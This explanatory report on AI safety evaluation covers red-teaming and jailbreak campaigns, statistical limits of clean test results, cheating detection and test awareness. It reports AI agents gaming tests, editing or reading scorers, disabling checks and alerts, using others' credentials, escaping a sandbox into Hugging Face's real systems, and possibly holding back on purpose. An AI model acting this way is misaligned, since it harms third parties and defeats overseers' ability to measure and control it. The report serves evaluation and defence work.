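Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of fixed safety tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. But developers can train models to resist those techniques, and real attackers can try others. A red team can drop an approach that isn't working and build on one that is, so it can find problems that a fixed test misses. However, its results depend on the team's skill, time and access as well as on the model. If one team breaks a model in an hour and another fails to break a different model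 in a week, the difference may be due to the teams rather than the models.

### What the team is looking for

Red-teamers searching for dangerous capabilities need a version of the model that refuses less, because refusals can hide what the model could help somebody do. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a checkpoint similar to the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. According to OpenAI's system card, CAISI's experts used the second checkpoint when the first refused. They judged GPT-5.5 marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

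In a search for safeguard failures, the team attacks the product as sold, with its refusals and filters in place, to see whether somebody could get harmful help from it. A method that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. The search doesn't measure the model's ability, because a jailbroken model may still give poor answers and safeguards that hold may be blocking a capable model.

Testers searching for misaligned behaviour look for harm that nobody asked the model to do. AISI, for example, tests whether Claude models sabotage research on AI safety. One design gives the model an ordinary research task, while another has it take over a trajectory in which sabotage has already begun. The second design can reveal a willingness to continue sabotage that would rarely show up in the first, but it can't show how often the model would start it.

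### Running a campaign

The developer first decides what counts as a failure. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI chose prompts for the most serious kinds of misuse and wrote rubrics that separated permitted from forbidden help. In biology, some testers used rubrics written by experts instead. Without a rubric, a red team may report harmless answers as successful attacks, or the developer may dismiss serious ones afterwards.

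The team needs people who know how to attack models and people who know the harmful subject well enough to tell useful instructions from nonsense. The developer also has to decide which version of the model the team attacks, how long it has, and whether it is told how the filters work. OpenAI can suspend customers' accounts for suspicious use. A team that is exempt from suspension can keep trying after an ordinary attacker would have lost access, so the report should state whether the team was exempt.

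The red team logs every attempt, successful or not, and how long it took. Someone else then reproduces each success and grades its severity, which depends on how much harm the answer would enable, how reliably the attack works, and how much skill it takes. The developer fixes the serious problems, and the team tests again.

Retesting should include both the old attacks and a new search. In OpenAI's campaigns with outside testers, persistent experts got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden biological help, although a separate classifier that checks for forbidden content caught the relevant high-priority cases. OpenAI reports that its final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the biology and cyber campaigns. This is good evidence that the fixes worked against those attacks, but it doesn't show how long a new team would need to find another jailbreak.

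In April 2026, AISI tested the same model and found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem.

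Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough, and that the company alone decided to release the model. It accepts that the updated safeguards may hold and that account bans add some protection. The criticism is fair, because AISI's six-hour figure applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced, and the institute has no figure for the ones customers received. A developer that wants to show its fixes work should give a new team at least as much time as the first team needed.

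### People, automated attackers and auditing agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, though it can miss some, and notes that the best current approaches combine automated and other methods. People are good at inventing new lines of attack and noticing when an odd answer deserves a follow-up, but they are expensive, and two teams will rarely search in the same way. An automated attacker is a program, usually built around another language model, that can make thousands of attempts cheaply and repeat the search on the next model. However, it may spend most of those attempts on variations of a few ideas.

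In December 2026, OpenAI described three approaches it combines to measure misalignment. One is fixed tests, which it uses to track known problems from one model to the next. These tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and a model may recognise them as tests.

OpenAI also monitors models during training and while its own staff use them, which covers a much wider range of tasks. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and models are difficult to compare when users and tasks keep changing. To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has different models continue the same de-identified conversations, with another model simulating the tools' responses.

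The third approach gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor can change the task and its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

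An automated auditor can test situations that are too dangerous to wait for in real use. But because it keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong, its success rate doesn't show how often the problem would occur in practice. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with human teams given the same time, so it's unclear how much each finds that the other would miss.

Once OpenAI has validated an auditor's finding, it builds a fixed test from it. Similarly, its jailbreak test for GPT-5.5 Instant uses attack strategies from internal human red-teaming exercises. These strategies adapt over a conversation, and the test scores answers by how much they would help someone do harm. A developer can use such fixed tests to check later models for the same problems. But if it trains models to pass a test, it needs a new search to find out whether they have learned anything more general.

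### Why one prompt is not enough

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model did better on tests somebody built. One of Anthropic's main criticisms is of single-prompt tests. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes the company as saying that people usually get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest a romance scam.

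Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so longer conversations produce more failures. If a model had a 2% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of turns and compare models over the same number.

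Anthropic also warns against using the refusal rate as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score while giving a person in crisis no help. An evaluator should measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers, or a developer could improve the model's score by making it refuse questions it should answer.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on closed models and found that the two ranked the models differently. A model's settings can matter as much as the number of turns. According to Cisco, where Conley and Chang work, switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about such results, but other researchers could check them by repeating the tests.

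### Success rates and expert hours

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful result. Like pass@k, it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because a model can look safe when each prompt is tried once and still be easy to break for anyone who can retry.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The chance of compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If these are the chances that at least one of 15 independent attacks succeeds, the average chance per attack is much lower, about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron.

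The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is a measure of the effort an attack requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

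If each system's time to jailbreak comes from a single search, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is constant from hour to hour. If the two systems were equally strong, the second would take at least 42 times as long to break only about 2% of the time, so it was probably harder to break. But the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times runs from about 1 to more than 1,600. Having several independent teams attack each system would narrow the interval.

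The improvement also doesn't extend to every system or subject. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent ones. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

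The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 does not show that safeguards have got worse since the seven-hour result, because one search concerned hacking and the other biology. The hours also measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak for the first time. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but once an expert publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it until the developer blocks it.

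### What a clean result allows

A search or test that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

No failures in 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

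This bound holds only if the scorer recognises failures. Anthropic warns that models acting as judges may miss harmful information, for instance because the answer also contains a safety warning. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 1 in 500.

The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 prompts often consist of many versions of a few ideas. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then

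effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 120 groups of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 300. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation.

When an expert red-teamer sends 3,000 messages, choosing each in response to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If she finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign would succeed is 95%, which rules out very little. Ten independent campaigns without a success lower the bound to 26%. Counting each message as a separate trial would make the same search look like strong evidence of safety.

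Finally, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Anthropic's Siren test places something useful outside the restricted area where an agent is supposed to work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside that area in 21% to 32% of cases. When the instructions described the area and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. An evaluator who tested only with clear rules could have badly underestimated the rate without them, even after thousands more trials.

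### Kaur's limit on clean results

Kaur goes further than the upper bound and asks how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. She compares an elevated failure rate p with an acceptable rate, which in her main examples is half as high. After n clean trials, the odds that the model has the elevated rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 trials and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, this factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the rate was elevated. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for stronger conclusions.

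| What the clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of the acceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leaves a model with the elevated rate under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Raises the odds of the acceptable rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Raises the odds of the acceptable rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

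How much evidence a developer needs before release depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, the test results must raise the odds that the model is safe a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to do this for a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not for 1 in 1,000. If developers can run at most 100,000 trials, a test with no failures could not double the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such rare failures and rely on other evidence.

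She also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At an elevated failure rate of 1 in 100, 520 trials would produce about five failures, so a single failure also favours the acceptable rate, though less strongly than no failures would. One reproducible failure is still enough for a lower-bound claim.

Kaur's analysis is more favorable to skilled red teams than to fixed tests. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To estimate real ones, a team has to try its methods on models known to be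 unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and known acceptable models may be hard to find.

AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, so knowing that they broke another one does little to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. This helps explain why AISI reports how many hours it took them.

Some of Kaur's assumptions are open to challenge. She takes the failure rates from published estimates, which are sparse. She also sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate, which makes the two hard to tell apart, although a much lower acceptable rate would cut the number of trials needed by about half at most. A more serious objection is that her limit applies to independent trials that record only whether the model failed. A test that measured how close the model came to failing could provide more information per prompt. Kaur accepts that a method needing far fewer trials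 for rare failures would change the limit, and she thinks the most important open question is whether adaptive searches can do this.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for measuring how close a model comes to failing. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test may still have, say, a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer. The risk adds up over many such queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

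The researchers estimate the elicitation probability of every query in a small test and fit a curve to the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, even though the test itself would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

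To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because a developer who relies on one may release an unsafe model.

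Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether at least one query would elicit such an answer more than half the time. Sampling answers this way requires hundreds of responses to each query and still can't measure very small probabilities.

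*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a cheaper way to estimate them, called importance sampling. The evaluator steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that they turn up often, then gives each answer a weight to correct for the steering:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the steered copy

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. The estimate can miss kinds of harmful answers that the steered copy never produces.

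Forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on many attacks generated by a cheap model or fewer generated by an expensive one. Jones and colleagues' method made the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' best attacks differed more than a hundredfold in elicitation probability, the method was right 79% of the time.

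The method extends a clean result to more queries of the same kind, but not to different ones. The researchers tested it on up to a thousand times as many queries as the original test contained, while a popular model may receive billions a day. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal may soon send queries unlike anything in the test, and the fitted curve doesn't apply to those. After release, the developer can refit the curve to the queries people send, which would at least show whether the worst of them are getting closer to producing a harmful answer.

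## Checking for cheating, broken tasks and leaked answers

A score of 40% means that the scorer accepted 40% of the attempts. In those attempts, the model may have done the work, found the answers online or tampered with the tests, and some of the rejected attempts may have been correct. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by reading trajectories, so she shouldn't believe a high or a low score until somebody has read at least a sample. AISI increasingly reads trajectories to supplement its pass rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

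### The order of checks

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise evaluators to deal with faults in the test environment first, because these distort any measurement of the model.

| Check | Signs in the trajectories | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Task faults | Hidden tests require something the instructions don't mention; incomplete work passes | Repair or drop the task for every model |
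| Tool failures | Missing commands, timeouts, truncated output | Fix the tool and rerun |
| Refusals | The model declines, or gives up and calls the task unsolvable | Rerun with a reduced-refusal version |
| Leaked answers | Very short successes; details that the instructions never gave | Block the source or replace the task |
| Cheating | The model edits tests, reads the scorer's files or writes code that works only for the test values | Close the loophole and rerun |

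If the scorer is faulty, neither successes nor failures mean anything, so evaluators check it first. A crashed tool can make a model look incapable or unwilling, so they repair the tools before counting refusals. They check for leaked answers before they check for cheating, because a model can use a leaked answer without breaking any rule, for instance by reproducing a solution it saw in training.

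Nobody can read every trajectory in a large evaluation. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a random sample plus suspicious runs, such as those that hit a limit, succeeded in very few steps, or came from a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Successes need reading as much as failures do, because an evaluator who reads only failures will fix the faults that lower the score but miss those that raise it.

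### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Even carefully checked benchmarks can contain many broken tasks. OpenAI had three experts review each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that were not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

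OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit may include more, especially ones with tests so lenient that o3 passed them without a proper fix.

Answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some problems. Leaks can hide broken tasks because a model that has seen the answer may still pass them, so success on a broken task is a reason to suspect a leak. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required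 but the problem didn't mention.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The real number could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's higher figures, which also count tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

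Frontier models had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587 out of 731. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests explain some of these successes. Others may come from lucky guesses at an unstated requirement or from memories of leaked code. Such flaws matter much more when an evaluator wants to know how much software work the model can do than when she compares two scaffolds on the same tasks, because both scaffolds face the same flaws.

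### Answers found during the test

A model can also find an answer while it is working. CAISI searched its older evaluation logs for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once by looking up a published solution. In two of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, o3 read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, and o4-mini passed five tasks by tricks such as disabling a failing check. Another benchmark required models to take a server offline by exploiting a known software flaw, but GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding.

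Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer from the wording of the challenge, and none succeeded. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. Cheating in a few per cent of successful runs barely changes an average score, but it could matter a lot for a claim about the upper bound of a model's ability if the affected tasks are the only hard ones it solved.

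CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or knew it was doing something wrong. This is a sensible definition for judging a score, because an unintended solution doesn't show the ability the task was built to measure. But the evaluator also has to make her intentions clear. One of CAISI's own prompts forbade models to look up any further information about a software flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. A model that obeyed such a rule would score lower than one that ignored it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre has rewritten its rules. It now runs coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in cyber evaluations to software installation and a few approved sites.

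### What an automated reader can do

CAISI had too many trajectories to read by hand, so it used language models to look for cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three models read each trajectory along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model returned a category, a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat. CAISI recommends starting with models that flag too much, because people checking the flagged cases can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the models missed.

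Automated readers are better at finding explicit signs of cheating than subtle ones. They can overlook things in long trajectories or report things that aren't there, so Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to make the readers cite the passage behind each finding. Several readers can also agree and still be wrong. *Transect* (2026) warns that readers forced to choose among unsuitable categories can give labels that are consistent but wrong.

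To check an automated reader, the evaluator samples trajectories from every category the reader uses, from successes and failures, and from cases it did not flag. People then label them without seeing the reader's labels, and several people should label cases that call for judgement. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a reader that sorted 400 trajectories by type of refusal agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so readers may do worse on cheating. The researchers also had to expand their definition of refusal after the review showed that some models had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable.

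Checking only the flagged cases can leave a lot of cheating undiscovered. Suppose 30 of 1,000 trajectories contain cheating, and the reader flags 27 of them along with 20 honest ones. People can quickly clear the 20, but three cheats remain among the 953 that the reader passed. If the evaluator reads 100 of those at random, she has a 72% chance of finding none. Finding none would also be compatible with as many as 26 missed cases, about the number that the reader caught. She would do better to read more of the trajectories where cheating is most likely, such as successes on tasks that the model should have found too hard.

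### Why RL makes cheating likelier

RL makes high-scoring attempts more common, no matter how the model got the score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard training task. In five, it rewrites the tests and passes, and 10 of the 95 honest attempts also pass. The average reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so by the GRPO formula given earlier, every passing attempt has an advantage of about +2.4. Because most honest attempts fail, the average advantage across all 95 is about −0.13. Training therefore makes cheating more common, and the effect is stronger when fewer honest attempts pass.

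During training, a model may learn a trick that works on only one task, or a general habit, such as looking for the scorer's files, that carries over into evaluations. According to *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to develop more serious misbehaviour. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited bugs in the scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the cheating.

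CAISI also cites a study in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. The models differed in many ways besides the amount of RL, so the study doesn't show how much of the cheating RL caused. Developers can train against cheating, but Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that RL may inadvertently train models to hide from monitors.

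### How to count a cheated run

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks. It solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 20, or 30% | The model could not have solved any of the 8 honestly |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20, or 70% | It could have solved all 8, or cheating is a fair way to succeed |
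| Discard them | 6 of 12, or 50% | It would have solved the 8 as often as the other 12 |

Counting cheats as failures suits a customer who would reject the work, but it is wrong for an upper-bound claim, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. The cautious figure for that claim is 70%. Discarding the runs probably inflates the model's score if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The scores also depend on catching the cheats. If the reader misses two of the eight and counts them as honest successes, the 30% becomes 40%.

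It is better to close the loopholes and run the eight tasks again. If the model then solves three of them, its score is 9 out of 20, or 45%, and nobody has to guess how many it could solve without cheating. But this takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make this choice when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

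METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to work out what the hidden tests contained.

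| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending only on how cheated runs are treated. The lowest figure depends on how well METR detected cheating and assumes that the model could not have done the same tasks honestly. Discarding the cheated runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit exceeds five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure.

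METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The trend is weak evidence, because an exceptional model would depart from it. The benchmark scores are more persuasive, even though OpenAI supplied them. Undetected cheating would normally have raised the scores, so it is unlikely to have hidden a much more capable model.

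METR was also reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without access to a developer's training and monitoring systems, which outside evaluators rarely have.

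### How often current models cheat

On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often models exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often several models did this across 25 scenarios. These rates can be compared with those in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models hard assignments in ten categories and planted opportunities to cheat. In one assignment, a model has to work out where a photograph was taken, and a clue leads to a file with the coordinates. A model that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it reads the file.

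| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7% to 9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Gray Swan reports the range for GPT-6 Astra as covering five models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in both tests, but the results for GPT-6 Astra differed greatly. The mix of tasks may explain this difference, since it affects the model's overall rate. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra never cheated when repairing software but always cheated on tedious calculations that it had to do without code. 25 scenarios can't represent everything an agent might do.

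The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in the instructions for a chess task, cheating fell sharply. Telling models to do their own work often reduced cheating, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told this. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that a model did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned. Evaluators therefore can't use a published cheating rate to correct their own results, and have to measure cheating on their own tasks.

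Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, but it also sells testing to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its customers include the makers of both the best and the worst models in the table, so being a customer evidently doesn't guarantee a developer a good result.

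Models seem to overstep much less often in ordinary use than in these tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would probably object to strongly in about 1 in 400 cases. Those tasks were not chosen to elicit such behavior, and the figure covers more than cheating.

### When a test reaches real systems

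In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the evaluation. IT之家 reports that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents broke in while trying to do well on the evaluation.

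To support an upper-bound claim about hacking, an evaluator needs a capable model that rarely refuses, a large inference budget and many attempts. These conditions also make an escape from the test environment more dangerous. An ordinary model might refuse to attack a real company, but an evaluator who has reduced the model's refusals can't rely on that. The environment has to contain the model even if it tries to get out.

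She should therefore block all outside connections by default and keep real passwords and keys out of the environment. Agents might get out even through a connection that only installs software, so local copies are safer. She should keep the scorer and the answers on a separate system that the agents can't reach. Phan and colleagues cite AISI's finding that agents probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak a solution, so that software needs the same protection as the network. Before the first run, a skilled team should try to break out of the environment.

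Reading trajectories only after a run ends is too late to prevent harm, so the evaluator can also have automated readers monitor agents as they work and stop a run as soon as an agent tries to reach anything outside the test. She should start with a few agents and small budgets, and increase both only if the containment holds. If she can't properly isolate a reduced-refusal model, she should leave testing it on offensive tasks to an organisation that can.

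Isolating the model from the internet may lower its score, because it can't look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker could. The evaluator can put copies of both inside the test environment. If the model still lacks something an attacker would have, she needs a larger safety margin.

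## Testing whether the model recognises the test or holds back

Cheating usually leaves evidence in a trajectory, such as an edited test or an opened answer file, but deliberate underperformance may not, because a deliberate mistake can look just like a genuine one. Claims about the upper bound of a model's capability rest on its failures, so an evaluator making such a claim has to consider whether the model was trying.

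An evaluator needs to ask separately whether the model recognises a test, whether it behaves differently as a result, and whether it is holding back on purpose. A model that recognises a capability test may do its best, just as students usually work harder when they know they are sitting an exam.

To check whether a model recognises a test, the evaluator can ask it directly or search its reasoning for remarks about tests. A model may be able to spot a test when asked but rarely mention it otherwise, so Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both the ability and the inclination in four models. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, the evaluator gives the model the same task with and without signs of a test. To find out whether the model holds back on purpose, the evaluator changes the consequences of a high score. If the model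 does badly only when a high score would block its release, lack of ability can't be the reason.

### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looks at where this recognition comes from. The researchers examined checkpoints from part of the RL that produced o3, before the model had any safety training. They gave these checkpoints alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of samples in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment.

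On capability tests the share stayed at zero throughout, so the result doesn't show that o3 had become suspicious of the tests that matter most here. But on both kinds of test, the model did more of what OpenAI calls metagaming, which means reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored. In one test, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. A likelier explanation is that RL strengthens metagaming because working out what a grader will reward often raises the score.

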